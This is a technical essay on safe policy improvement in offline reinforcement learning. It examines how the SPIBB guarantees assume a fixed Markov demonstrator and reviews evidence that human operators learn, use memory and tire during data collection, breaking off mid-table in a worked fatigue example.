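# Demonstrators who learn, tire or drift during data collection, and guarantees that assume a fixed baseline policy

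## What does a baseline-relative guarantee assume about the demonstrator?

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision rule from a fixed record of past decisions, without letting the learner try out actions. It suits work where trial and error would be too dangerous or expensive, such as medical treatment or the control of machinery. However, the new rule may perform worse than the one it replaces. Methods for safe policy improvement address this risk by guaranteeing that, with high probability, the new rule performs at most a stated margin below the old one.

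If the old rule is a computer program, engineers can look up what it would do in any situation. Very often, however, the record comes from a person, the demonstrator, such as a clinician or a robot operator. Engineers can't look up a person's rule, so they have to estimate it from the record, and the proofs that cover this case assume the person follows one fixed rule that maps situations to actions. But people improve with practice, they tire, and their supervisors change the instructions during data collection. To see how this affects the guarantee, we first need a few definitions so that we can find where the proofs use the fixed rule.

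### A thousand episodes from one operator

Suppose a teleoperator, a person who steers a robot arm by remote control, records 1,000 attempts at moving a can from one bin to another, 100 a day for ten working days. Each attempt is an episode. At each step of an episode, the log holds a state (where the arm, gripper and can are), an action (the small movement or gripper command the operator chose) and a reward (a number that scores the step). In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 when the can lands in the right bin and 0 otherwise.

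The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number just below 1. With γ = 0.95, a can that lands at step 20 yields a return of about 0.36 and one that lands at step 40 about 0.13, so faster successes have higher returns. If every reward lies between −R_max and R_max, no return can exceed R_max/(1 − γ) in size, which is 20 for R_max = 1 and γ = 0.95.

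A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. The behaviour policy is the one that produced the logged actions, which here is whatever rule the operator followed. The baseline is the policy that a new policy must match or beat, and here it is the behaviour policy or an estimate of it. A policy's performance is its expected return from the start of an episode.

The proof further down relies mainly on a policy's occupancy, which is the expected number of visits to each pair of state and action during an episode, with a visit at step t counting γ^t. A policy's performance is the sum, over all pairs, of the occupancy times the average reward. Two policies with nearly the same occupancy therefore perform nearly the same, whatever the rewards are.

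Two clocks run through the operator's log. One counts steps within an episode and restarts with every new can. The other is collection time, the position of an episode in the whole ten days. The assumption of a fixed rule has two halves, and it helps to keep them apart:

- A policy is Markov if its action probabilities depend only on the current state and not on what came before. An operator who has just fumbled a grasp, and now approaches more slowly from a position she would otherwise leave at speed, does not follow a Markov policy.
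- A policy is stationary if its action probabilities in a given state stay the same throughout collection. (Textbooks often use the word for a policy that ignores the step within the episode.) An operator who hesitated above the can on day one and no longer does on day ten is not stationary, even if on any single day she reacts to nothing but the picture in front of her.

Someone who pauses for two seconds after every grasp, from the first episode to the last, is stationary without being Markov.

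### The promise, and how baseline bootstrapping keeps it

Write ρ(π) for the performance of a policy π in the real environment, π_b for the baseline and π_new for the policy that comes out of training. The promise is

P( ρ(π_new) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

where ζ is the margin and δ the accepted chance of failure. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, turned it into a practical algorithm, SPIBB for short. The algorithm first builds a model of the environment from the log: for each state-action pair, how often each next state followed and what the average reward was. Such a model deserves trust only where the log holds plenty of samples. SPIBB therefore sets a threshold, N_∧, and wherever a state-action pair has fewer than N_∧ samples, the new policy must copy the baseline's probability for that action in that state. The rest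 of the probability in each state goes to whichever well-sampled action has the highest estimated value. The algorithm then re-evaluates the resulting policy in the model and repeats the step until nothing changes.

In an invented example, the operator visits a state 100 times and chooses its four available actions 60, 35, 4 and 1 times. With a threshold of 7, the new policy keeps the baseline's probabilities for the two rare actions and puts the remaining probability on whichever common action looks better.

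The margin that Laroche and colleagues prove is

ζ = (4V_max/(1 − γ)) · sqrt( (2/N_∧) · log(2|X||A|2^|X| / δ) ) − (the gain over the baseline inside the model)

with |X| states, |A| actions and V_max an upper limit on the size of returns. A high threshold shrinks the first term and leaves the new policy little room to differ from the baseline. A low one does the reverse.

The online counterpart, for a learner that acts in the world, is conservative exploration. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) requires that at every point in time the learner's expected cumulative reward stays above (1 − α) times what a known "stationary Markov randomized policy" would have collected. This floor would move if the baseline were a person who changes. Because the floor applies to the running total, a learner can build up a margin above it by playing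 the baseline early and use that margin for experiments later. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) removes this freedom by applying the constraint to each episode.

The offline formulation has changed little since 2019. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) still defines the problem as having one behaviour policy, which produced the log. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a shield, which limits the new policy to provably safe actions, but it also starts from "a given baseline policy, which is assumed to be safe".

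### When nobody has the baseline

SPIBB takes the baseline's probabilities as an input. Laroche and colleagues defend this with cases such as a policy that engineers trained in a simulator, or a dialogue system that experts wrote by hand, and there it seems reasonable. The operator with her cans cannot supply a table of probabilities. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, asked whether the promise survives if one reads the baseline off the log instead. Their estimate is a ratio of counts,

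π̂_b(a|x) = N(x,a) / N(x)

the number of times the demonstrator took action a in state x, divided by the number of visits to x. (For states that the log never visits, all actions get equal probability.) The counts run over all steps and all episodes together, so this is a pooled estimate, one policy for the whole log. Their formal definition of the log already contains the assumption. Every action in it is a draw from the same π_b given the current state, and each record carries the step within its episode but no field for collection time.

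The theorem states what the substitution costs. An algorithm that achieves margin ζ with the true baseline achieves, with the estimate, the margin

ζ + (2R_max/(1 − γ)) · sqrt( (3|X||A| + 4 log(1/δ′)) / (2N) )

where N is the number of episodes, and the chance of failure rises from δ to δ + 2δ′. The comparison is still with the true π_b. No setting of the algorithm reduces the extra term, and Simão and colleagues explain why it could not be otherwise: one could take an empty log, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and claim a safe improvement over that policy. The term depends on the number of episodes and not on the number of steps, because the steps within one episode hang together and a few very long episodes can still be a poor sample.

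### Where the proof uses one fixed policy

The proof is short enough to go through whole.

1. Split the difference. The new policy's performance minus the true baseline's equals [ρ(π_new) − ρ(π̂_b)] + [ρ(π̂_b) − ρ(π_b)], that is, new policy against estimate plus estimate against truth. *Fixed policy used:* ρ(π_b) has to be a single number. An operator who got better over ten days has no such number.

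2. Bound new policy against estimate. Here the SPIBB guarantee applies with π̂_b in the role of the baseline. The justification is that the count ratio is the maximum-likelihood estimate, hence at least as likely to have produced the log as the true policy was, hence a possible behaviour policy. *Fixed policy used:* the count ratio is the likeliest source of the log only among policies that are both stationary and Markov. A sequence of different policies can fit the same log better.

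3. Turn estimate against truth into occupancies. The gap in performance is at most R_max times the summed absolute difference between the two occupancies. This holds for any two policies and adds no assumption about the demonstrator.

4. Go by way of the log. The distance between the estimate's occupancy and the true one is at most the distance from the true occupancy to the log's observed discounted visits, plus the distance from the estimate's occupancy to those same visits. This is the triangle inequality and again assumes nothing new.

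5. Bound the distance from truth to log. This is the lemma that needs independent, identically distributed episodes. Scale the distance by (1 − γ), so that the visits of one episode sum to 1. The chance that the scaled distance reaches ε is then at most (2^(|X||A|) − 2) · exp(−Nε²/2). To get there, pick any set of state-action pairs and add up, over all N episodes, the share of visits that fall in it. Swapping one episode for another moves the sum by at most 1, so McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result on sums of this kind, keeps it close to its mean. The factor in front counts all the sets one could have picked. *Fixed policy used, twice:* McDiarmid's inequality needs independent episodes, which an operator who learns from yesterday's failures does not supply. It does not need identical ones. Those come in where the proof sets the mean of the sum equal to N times the occupancy of the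 one policy π_b.

6. Bound the distance from estimate to log. Simão and colleagues point out that the estimate comes from this very log, argue that the correlation can only bring the two closer together, and reuse the lemma. Hence the factor of 2 in the theorem. *Fixed policy used:* the lemma concerns a policy and a log that it generated, so π̂_b once more stands in as the source of all N episodes.

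The appeals to likelihood and correlation are informal arguments, while the rest is derived. Both depend on the estimated policy being a plausible source of the log. The paper acknowledges this by allowing other estimators only if each remains "a policy that could have generated the dataset". If the demonstrator changed during data collection, no single policy generated the dataset, and what the estimate represents must be explained separately.

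### How large is the added loss?

The figures in this subsection are illustrative calculations from the published formulas, not published results. Suppose a coarse model of the operator's task has 50 states and 4 actions, with N = 1,000, γ = 0.95, R_max = 1 and δ′ = 0.05. Then 3|X||A| = 600 and 4 log(1/δ′) ≈ 12. Dividing their sum, 612, by 2,000 gives 0.306, whose square root is 0.553. Multiplying by the factor in front, 2/0.05 = 40, gives an added loss of about 22.

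Returns in this setting lie between −20 and 20. If the baseline's return is 0, a margin of 22 below it rules out nothing. Even if the baseline has the best possible return, 20, the margin allows a new policy whose return is about −2. The term shrinks with the square root of N, so reducing it to 2 would take about 122,000 episodes, or nearly five years of work at 100 episodes a day. An operator would be very unlikely to behave the same way for that long.

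SPIBB's own margin is looser still. With δ = 0.05 and N_∧ = 7, a threshold that Simão and colleagues use in their experiments, its first term is about 5,650. So neither formula is a usable forecast of how far performance will drop. The theorem does establish that the performance loss from estimating the baseline goes to zero as episodes accumulate, provided the baseline is one fixed policy. For logs of realistic size, the evidence about performance has to come from the experiments.

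### What happened in the experiments

In their first test, Simão and colleagues generated random environments with 50 states and 4 actions, where the only reward was 1 for reaching the hardest-to-reach state. The baselines were also random policies, tuned to perform nine-tenths of the way from uniformly random play to the optimum. The baselines produced logs of 10 to 2,000 episodes, and the team ran each setting with 250,000 random seeds.

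With few episodes in the log, the estimated baseline run on its own did slightly worse on average than the true one, and its worst 1 per cent of outcomes were clearly lower. Its average caught up quickly as the log grew. SPIBB did slightly better on average with the estimated baseline than with the true one, and from around 100 episodes the worst 1 per cent of outcomes were also close. At 100 episodes, with the γ and δ′ used above, the formula for the added loss gives about 70, while returns in these environments lie between 0 and 1. The authors saw a similar gain with a softer version of the algorithm. They suggest that errors in the estimate sometimes favour the best action in a state, and that where they favour a bad action, the algorithm learns to choose a different one.

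That softer version comes from Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*. SPIBB either copies the baseline or ignores it, whereas Soft-SPIBB gives each state a budget ε for departures from the baseline, and a departure uses more of that budget when the log has less data on the action. The proof of its main bound needs an extra condition on how model error carries over from one step to the next, and the bound is looser than SPIBB's, growing with the cube of the horizon 1/(1 − γ).

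Simão and colleagues' second test used a simulated helicopter with continuous position and velocity and nine actions. An episode ends with a reward of −1 if the helicopter flies too fast, and with a reward between −1 and 10 if it leaves the permitted area, depending on how near it is to the top-right corner. Because no state recurs exactly, they could not count visits, so they trained a neural network to predict the logged actions and used this clone as their estimate of the baseline. They generated 1,000 logs for each algorithm. The table gives average performance and, in brackets, the share of runs that beat the true baseline's average.

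| Policy or algorithm | 3,000 transitions | 10,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|
| True baseline, run as it is | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| Neural clone, run as it is | 1.47 (0.2%) | 1.88 (3.2%) |
| SPIBB with true baseline | 2.85 (92.8%) | 3.34 (99.2%) |
| SPIBB with neural clone | 2.29 (58.2%) | 2.97 (97.3%) |
| Soft-SPIBB with true baseline | 2.99 (99.0%) | 3.54 (100%) |
| Soft-SPIBB with neural clone | 2.48 (76.0%) | 3.30 (99.6%) |
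| Double-DQN, with no baseline | −0.77 (0.1%) | 0.25 (7.6%) |

The best argument for the whole approach is the comparison with Double-DQN, a standard deep reinforcement-learning method with no safety mechanism. The results were weaker with a cloned baseline. The clone's return was 0.8 points below that of the policy it copied on the small logs and 0.4 points below on the large ones. With SPIBB on the small logs, using the clone reduced the share of runs that beat the true baseline from 93 to 58 per cent. Every log in both tests came from a fixed policy, so these figures measure only the loss from estimating a stationary Markov baseline, and any loss from a changing demonstrator would be additional.

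### Do people act on the current state alone?

The ratio of counts erases memory within an episode too. Imagine that the operator always hovers above the can for exactly ten steps and then closes the gripper. In that state the log shows ten waits for every grasp, so the estimate waits with probability 10/11 at each step. A robot that follows it will grasp at once in 9 per cent of episodes, and in about 6 per cent it will still be hovering after 30 steps. The operator never did either. (The numbers are again an illustration.)

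Robot learning supplied early evidence that real operators act on memory. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, the study behind the robomimic benchmark, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained two kinds of imitator on the same recordings: a plain network that receives only the current state, and a recurrent one that carries information from step to step. On 200 demonstrations by one experienced operator, in a task where two arms hand over a hammer, success rose from 17.3 per cent without memory to 71.3 per cent with it. For fitting a square nut over a rod, the gain was small with one operator (78.7 to 84.0) and larger with recordings from six (52.7 to 78.0). On data from successive checkpoints of a reinforcement-learning agent, adding memory raised success by only four or five points. These results are consistent with demonstrators who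 act on memory, though a recurrent network could also gain by picking up which of the six operators is at the controls. In the hardest task, however, hanging a tool on a frame, memory lowered success from 29.3 to 19.3 per cent, although it raised success from 20.0 to 67.3 when the input was camera images.

Later work changed the demonstrator and held the learner constant, which is the cleaner test. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained policies that receive two frames of history and predict fifteen actions, and varied how many of those actions the robot carries out before it looks again. With human recordings, success peaked at an intermediate number. With a scripted demonstrator that was Markov by construction, the robot did best when it looked again after every action. When the script included human-like habits, such as pauses of hidden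 length and repeated attempts at alignment, success again peaked at an intermediate number. Even with human recordings, policies given a longer history of 16 or 20 frames did best on a furniture-assembly task when they looked again after one or two actions. On a real robot tipping a single pill out of a bottle, policies that looked again after every second action succeeded in 50 per cent of 20 trials with two frames of history and in 90 per cent with eight.

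Researchers still disagree about how much of this is due to memory. The main rival explanation is that small errors compound, and that acting for longer stretches without new observations gives them fewer chances to do so. Zeng and colleagues discuss a 2025 result by Zhang and colleagues in which long stretches helped even with a deterministic Markov demonstrator. Zeng and colleagues got the same result with their own scripted demonstrator when they had only 100 recordings. One explanation they suggest for the Zhang result is that the demonstrator succeeded only about 70 per cent of the time, and keeping only successful episodes can make the remaining behaviour depend on history even if the original did not. Lazzati and colleagues, in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), find that history-dependence and compounding errors both play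 a role. On the robomimic tasks they also find a further benefit, which they attribute to an averaging effect.

Lei and colleagues, in *VPWEM* (2026), describe robomimic as an "(almost) Markovian" benchmark, on which their memory-equipped policy only matches the others. That need not contradict the 2021 findings, because a task can be solvable from the current state even when the people performing it act on what they remember. Giving the learner more history does not reliably solve the problem either. Mark and colleagues report in *BPP* (2026) that doing so naively lowered performance in two of four real-world tasks, and in one of them the robot sometimes went through the motions of dropping an object with nothing in its gripper.

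## How do practice and fatigue change what a demonstrator does?

Memory within an episode breaks the Markov half of the assumption. The stationary half requires an operator to act the same way in the same position on day ten of data collection as on day one. That is doubtful, because people get better at a task with practice and tire when they repeat it many times in a day. Psychologists have long studied both effects, but roboticists have often treated them as a nuisance in experiments about something else, so some of the best evidence comes from studies that didn't involve robots.

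### The shape of improvement

If you plot the time someone needs for a task against the number of times she has done it, the curve usually drops steeply and then flattens. The classic formula for it is the power law of practice,

T(n) = A + B·n^(−β)

where T(n) is the time for the nth attempt, A is the time she would need after unlimited practice, B is the part of her first attempt that practice can remove, and β sets how quickly it goes. The main rival is an exponential curve,

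T(n) = A + B·e^(−rn)

Each attempt removes a constant share, r, of the remaining excess on the exponential curve, but a shrinking share, β/n, on the power curve. For practical purposes, an exponential learner therefore stops improving after some number of attempts, while a power-law learner continues to improve slowly and indefinitely.

For about two decades, researchers favored the power law as a description of how people improve with practice, as Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018) recount in *Refining the Law of Practice*. In 1981 Newell and Rosenbloom averaged the data across participants in each of 15 experiments, on tasks from motor skills to problem solving, and found that a power law fitted better than an exponential in all 15. In 2000 Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort fitted each person and condition separately in 17 data sets, and found that the exponential fitted better in most cases.

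Both results can be right because of averaging, as an invented example shows. Two operators start at the same speed and will end at the same speed. Both learn exponentially, one with a learning rate of r = 0.1 and the other with r = 0.005. At the start, the gap between their average time and its final value shrinks by about 5 per cent per can. By the 50th can, the fast learner has almost nothing left to gain, so most of the improvement comes from the slow one, and the gap shrinks by only 0.6 per cent per can. The average's learning rate has fallen ninefold although neither operator's has changed, and a steadily falling learning rate is characteristic of a power law.

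Surgical training offers a similar real case. In *Dominant hand, non-dominant hand, or both?*, participants tied the same knot with keyhole instruments 69 times in a row. Most individual learning curves fitted a single exponential, while the group curves fitted a sum of two exponentials, one fast and one slow.

Evans and colleagues then put the question again with better statistics. An exponential could have won in 2000 merely because it bends more easily to fit noise, so they compared the formulas by how well each should predict data it had not seen. They also added a delay parameter τ, which allows for people who make little progress at first and then speed up:

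T(n) = A + B·(τ + 1)/(τ + e^(rn))

With τ = 0 this is the plain exponential. The delayed exponential did best in a clear majority of the task types they examined. Three of the four also wrote the 2000 paper, so they were not neutral, but the method answers the most obvious objection to that paper.

To see how much the choice of curve matters for one operator and her thousand cans, suppose for illustration that she needs 60 steps for the first can, would need 20 after endless practice, and follows a power law with β = 0.5. She takes 33 steps for the tenth can, 24 for the hundredth and 21.3 for the thousandth. She saves 38.7 steps per can over ten days, 36 of them on day one, so 93 per cent of the change occurs in the first tenth of the episodes. This share is (1 − 100^(−β))/(1 − 1000^(−β)), which doesn't depend on A or B. With slower learning, at β = 0.2, it is still 80 per cent.

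If learning follows an exponential curve, the share of the change that occurs in the first hundred cans depends on the rate r. It is 99 per cent when r = 0.05 and 27 per cent when r = 0.003. Someone who plans to discard day one as a warm-up because a group study found a power law may be right about the group's average but badly wrong about a particular operator.

The baseline's performance changes with her speed, although it is a single number in the proof. With the discount factor of 0.95 used earlier, and if she never drops a can, her return under the power law rises from 0.05 on the first can to 0.29 on the hundredth and 0.34 on the last.

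All these formulas describe smooth improvement, but individual people often improve unevenly. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analyzed 25,280 curves from Lumosity, a commercial brain-training website. Each curve contained one person's first 500 scores on one of four tasks. The average curve for each task followed a single power law almost perfectly (R² above 0.99), but the individual curves were fitted significantly better by several power laws joined end to end, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. At the transitions between pieces, performance typically dipped briefly and then rose above its old level.

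Donner and Hardy interpret each join as a change of strategy. In their account, people improve at one way of doing the task, with diminishing returns, until they switch to another that is worse at first but better in the end. They observed only the scores, so the strategies are inferred. Their procedure also found a join in 18 per cent of simulated curves that had none. The general picture has other support from Suzuki and Ohnishi (2009), *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice*, which studied the plateaus, slumps and spurts around the power law during long practice on a simple assembly task. That task is closer to a robot operator's work than a screen game is.

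This kind of learning is harder to handle in a log of demonstrations because a new strategy shifts the action probabilities all at once in the states where it differs from the old one, while gradual improvement shifts them a little each day. A group curve doesn't show when these sudden shifts happen. As a partial remedy, Evans and colleagues mention older findings that plateaus tend to disappear when people can rest and when the initial instructions include the best strategy. A well-briefed operator with regular breaks should therefore come closer to the textbook curve than one who has to work out the controls alone.

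### How quickly robot operators improve

Published learning curves for robot operators are mostly short and steep. In *TeleopLab* (2025), students used a remotely controlled arm to take measurements on specimens. They averaged about 140 seconds per measurement in the first ten trials and about 80 seconds by the 30th, then settled at 60 to 80 seconds around the 40th. Their times also varied less with practice. The longest early trials were those in which students dropped specimens or misread the camera views. The narrower spread matters for a guarantee as much as the faster average, because an operator who becomes more consistent has changed her action probabilities.

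Practice may not improve every part of a task. *Evaluating Lightweight Contact Feedback in Dual-Operator Collaborative Humanoid Teleoperation* (2026) had pairs of people steer a humanoid robot through four blocks of attempts in one session. The time to flip an object over fell by 25 per cent per block, reaching an estimated 43 per cent of its starting value by the fourth. The researchers detected no trend in the same pairs' times for the flip back (6 per cent per block, p = 0.34). All eight failed attempts were on the flip-over, five of them in the first block. There may have been less to learn on the flip back, which took a median of 30 seconds in the first block, against 81 for the flip-over.

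If that pattern is common, a demonstrator's policy can be nearly stationary in one region of the state space while changing substantially in another, and a single learning curve for the whole task will hide the difference. Change is also hard to detect over a few attempts. In the same data, the scatter from one attempt to the next within a block was a factor of about 1.5, larger than the effect of a whole block of practice.

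Experts at a task still have to learn a robot's controls, so a hospital that records its best surgeons during their first week with a new robot is recording people who are beginners at the controls. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026), nine surgeons and residents and seven novices moved an instrument of the kind used inside the eye, both by hand and through a robot. Completion time fell by 27 seconds per trial over four trials and had not levelled off by the last. The novices improved when working by hand, while the surgeons and residents showed no trend, as expected with a familiar tool. Both groups improved steeply when using the robot.

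Other studies suggest that practice effects last beyond a session but are uneven. The single pilot in *Hands-free Telelocomotion of a Wheeled Humanoid toward Dynamic Mobile Manipulation via Teleoperation* (2022) took an average of 12.65 seconds to steer around a course of cones on day one and 11.41 seconds on day three with the same control settings, but showed no significant change on a straight course. With more sensitive settings, which the pilot had chosen along the way, the cones took 8.79 seconds, but that comparison mixes practice with a change in the controls. In the pilot study for *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026), with three operators and 30 trials per task, operators improved less steadily without automatic feedback on the quality of their demonstrations, and often stopped improving at a lower level.

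None of these curves runs much past 40 trials. They cover only the start of a log like our operator's, where most of the change would occur under a power law, and don't show what happens during the other nine days. The brain-training data reach 500 attempts, and people were still switching strategy well into the series, but those are scores on a 45-second screen game, which is very different from operating a robot arm.

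### Faster, or different?

Does an operator who merely speeds up follow a new policy? It depends on what the log counts as an action.

Suppose a clinician's log records each patient's condition and the drug she prescribed. If she starts making the same decisions in half the time, the log and the behaviour policy stay the same. The action probabilities would change only if she prescribed differently for the same kind of patient.

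Robot logs usually record speed as part of the action. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, compared three ways of demonstrating a task to a robot arm, and stored each action as the change in the gripper's position and orientation over one time step. Our operator's log is similar. In this format, an operator who approaches the can along exactly the same path at twice the speed moves the gripper further in each step, so her action changes in every state along the path. If the log held only the points she steered towards, it would not record her speed, and her policy could count as stationary.

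So for teleoperation even pure speed usually breaks stationarity. It would still be useful to know whether people also change their choices, because no clever choice of action format can remove that. Mandlekar, Booher and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk*, collected some of the most direct evidence. Over one week, 54 people controlled three real robot arms from a distance by moving their smartphones, and produced 2,144 demonstrations, about 40 each on average. After a five-minute tutorial and a supervised hour they could carry on by themselves. On two of the tasks, searching a bin for objects and spreading out laundry, the team plotted three quantities against the number of demonstrations a person had already given:

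- Completion time fell steadily.
- Effort, which the team calculated from how far people moved the phone, stayed about the same.
- Rotation of the phone increased.

People who had simply sped up would have made the same movements faster. These people learned to turn the gripper more, and this is a change in which action they chose. One caution concerns who stayed. Because everyone could stop after the first hour, the people with many demonstrations behind them may have been the keen or able ones from the beginning, and some of the trend may reflect them. (The third task, building the tallest tower out of cups and bowls, is missing from this analysis since most people used the full five minutes allowed, however good they were.)

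Practice also changes the choices people make when they guide a robot by hand. *Consistency Matters* (Sakr, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asked 24 people to move a robot's arm around a cardboard box and press buttons on it. At first, participants pushed the robot's shoulder joint to its limit to keep clear of the box, but with practice they found smoother ways around. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026), operators had to align a virtual marker with a physical one, and they initially slowed down as they improved. Fewer than half of the operators' first two runs succeeded, but by the sixth trial everyone succeeded. The average duration had risen because people had become more careful, so they would have seemed to be getting worse if judged only by speed.

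Sakr and colleagues, unlike most researchers, also measured how this change in demonstrators affects a robot that learns from them. For each participant and each round of nine demonstrations, they trained a separate policy and tested it in simulation. Policies from the first round reached the button in 52 per cent of cases, and policies from the sixth and last round in 85 per cent. On button positions that nobody had demonstrated, success rose from 51 to 70 per cent. In a second study, 30 people guided a different robot to move a bottle without spilling, practised the hardest pick-up position, and then repeated the original demonstrations. The success score of the trained policies rose from 0.66 to 0.80. The learning algorithm and the number of demonstrations stayed the same, so the difference most likely came from the demonstrators. However, everyone in the second study practised, so it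 cannot separate the effect of that practice from the effect of simply repeating the task.

Most of these experiments recorded early attempts in order to measure them, but datasets for training robots often include them because somebody wanted more data. In *Offline Imitation Learning Through Graph Search and Retrieval*, Yin and Abbeel (2024) count it as an advantage of their set-up that recordings of people practising can serve as demonstrations, provided that the person eventually succeeds. This condition excludes total failures but keeps the missed grasps, second attempts and slow approaches that came before success. On real tasks such as picking up a nut with tweezers, Yin and Abbeel saw ordinary imitation policies repeat the failed human attempts, sometimes recovering as the human had and sometimes getting stuck. Their method, which gives less weight to segments that do not advance the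 task, repeated failed attempts less often and raised success with the tweezers from 48 to 76 per cent.

### What tiredness does to decisions

Fatigue, by contrast, makes people perform worse. One of its clearest forms is the vigilance decrement, the decline in how often people notice rare signals during a long watch. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s with his clock test. For two hours, observers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular jumps, and they had to report the occasional double jump. They missed noticeably more double jumps after the first half hour. The broader term, time-on-task effects, includes slower reactions, more variable timing and more errors as uninterrupted work goes on.

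An observer may miss a signal because she has become worse at telling a double jump from a single one, because she has become more reluctant to report one when in doubt, or because her attention has lapsed altogether. A behaviour policy describes only the resulting actions. In an invented example, our operator closes the gripper in a certain state 60 per cent of the time when she is fresh and otherwise waits. Late in the day she fails to react in one step out of ten, which the log records as another wait. Her logged probability of closing the gripper drops to 54 per cent, although her intentions have not changed.

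Researchers disagree more about whether tiredness also changes deliberate decisions. The best-known medical evidence is *Time of Day and the Decision to Prescribe Antibiotics* (Linder and colleagues, 2014), which examined 21,867 visits to 204 primary-care clinicians for acute respiratory infections, many of which antibiotics cannot help. The clinicians prescribed antibiotics at 44 per cent of the visits. Compared with the first hour of a clinic session, the adjusted odds of a prescription were 1.01 times as high in the second hour, 1.14 times in the third and 1.26 times in the fourth. The odds rose in both morning and afternoon sessions. If a clinician prescribed for 40 per cent of patients in the first hour, odds 1.26 times as high would mean about 46 per cent in the fourth.

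This would clearly violate stationarity in a log of prescriptions. But Linder and colleagues did not measure fatigue, and patients were not randomly assigned to appointment times, so something other than fatigue may explain the pattern. Clinicians who are running late may prescribe to end a visit quickly, and patients who come at noon may differ from those who come at nine in unrecorded ways.

A newer and larger-scale test, *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025), found no evidence of fatigue affecting the decisions of nurses on a Swedish telephone advice line. The researchers preregistered their analysis. The design is better for isolating fatigue because the queue, rather than the nurse or the caller, largely determined who spoke to whom, so the mix of cases was less likely to change over a shift. The result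 doesn't overturn the antibiotic finding, since telephone triage is a different job and the nurses may have been able to pace themselves, but it suggests that a time-of-day pattern shouldn't be attributed to fatigue without further evidence.

The most famous study in this area shows how such a reading can fail. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65 per cent at the start of each session to nearly zero by the end, then returned to about 65 per cent after the judges had eaten.

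Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied in the same year that the order of cases was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who rarely succeed, tended to come last. Danziger and his co-authors answered that the effect remained when they accounted for legal representation. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner argued that because favourable rulings take longer, judges who avoid starting a long case shortly before a break will end each session with mostly short refusals, even if they are not tired. His simulations suggested that the original paper had overestimated the effect. Tiredness might still have some effect, but a fall from 65 per cent to nearly zero seems far too large to attribute to it.

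The same objection applies to robot data. In the second study by Sakr and colleagues, the pick-up positions went from easy to hard within each phase, so a decline during a phase would not have been evidence that people were tiring. Similarly, if our operator's supervisor brings out the dented cans in the afternoon, her log will show a decline whether or not she is tiring.

### Tired robot demonstrators

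Physical fatigue is easier to measure than mental fatigue, because muscles' electrical activity changes as they tire. In *Exploration of muscle fatigue effects in bioinspired robot learning from sEMG signals*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2018) recorded this activity with electrodes on the skin while a person gave 30 demonstrations to a Baxter robot. They used the signal's strength and frequency over short intervals to estimate how tired the demonstrator was. They then sorted the demonstrations into six groups by fatigue, weighted each group, and fitted a model of the movement to the weighted data. The robot completed the task, and its path was much closer to that of a demonstrator with little fatigue.

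This is evidence that tiredness affected the movements themselves, at least for this demonstrator, since otherwise the weights would have made no difference. We cannot estimate the size of the effect in general from thirty demonstrations on one robot. The method also assumes that the robot should copy the rested demonstrator. That seems sensible for the path of an arm, but it is still a choice about which version of the demonstrator should count.

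In the other robotics work described here, researchers design their experiments to offset fatigue but don't measure it. *Smooth Operator* (2026) compared four ways of translating hand movements to a robot hand. Its 18 operators tried the four methods in different orders, which formed a balanced Latin square, an arrangement in which each method appears equally often in each position and follows each of the others equally often. If people improve or tire over the four blocks, every method gains or loses about equally. The operators had two minutes to get used to each method and were not allowed to rehearse the task, because the researchers wanted to capture early adaptation.

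Li and colleagues solved the same problem for a single demonstrator, who practised each interface equally beforehand and then gave 100 demonstrations per interface for each of three tasks, switching interfaces every ten demonstrations. The total was 900, as many as our operator gives in nine days. Switching spreads any drift evenly over the three sets, which keeps the comparison between interfaces fair but leaves the drift in the data. Participants in the accompanying user study found it most intuitive to guide the arm by hand, but most would not choose it for large-scale collection because they expected the physical load to tire them. The study did not measure whether it did.

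These robot studies lack a long log from one operator that records breaks and some measure of the operator's state. With such a log, one could measure how much the operator's actions change over a working day. The clinical studies have clock times and tens of thousands of decisions, but differences in the mix of cases make it hard to tell how much the clinicians themselves change.

### Practice and fatigue in the same log

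The effects of practice accumulate over the whole recording effort, while fatigue builds up within a session and recedes after a break. A demonstrator's performance can therefore be expected to decline during the day, recover overnight, and improve gradually from one day to the next.

A simple model, again an illustration with invented numbers, shows what this does to a log. Let the operator's practice follow the power law from before, and let each can within a day add 0.06 steps of tiredness, which vanish overnight. On day s, for the kth can of the day,

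T(s,k) = 20 + 40·n^(−0.5) + 0.06·(k − 1), with n = 100(s − 1) + k

| Can | From practice | From fatigue | Steps in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, first | 60.0 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| Day 1, 30th | 27.3 | 1.7 | 29.0 |
| Day 1, 50th | 25.7 | 2.9 | 28.6 |
| Day 1, last | 24.0 | 5.9 | 29.9 |
| Day 2, first | 24.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 |
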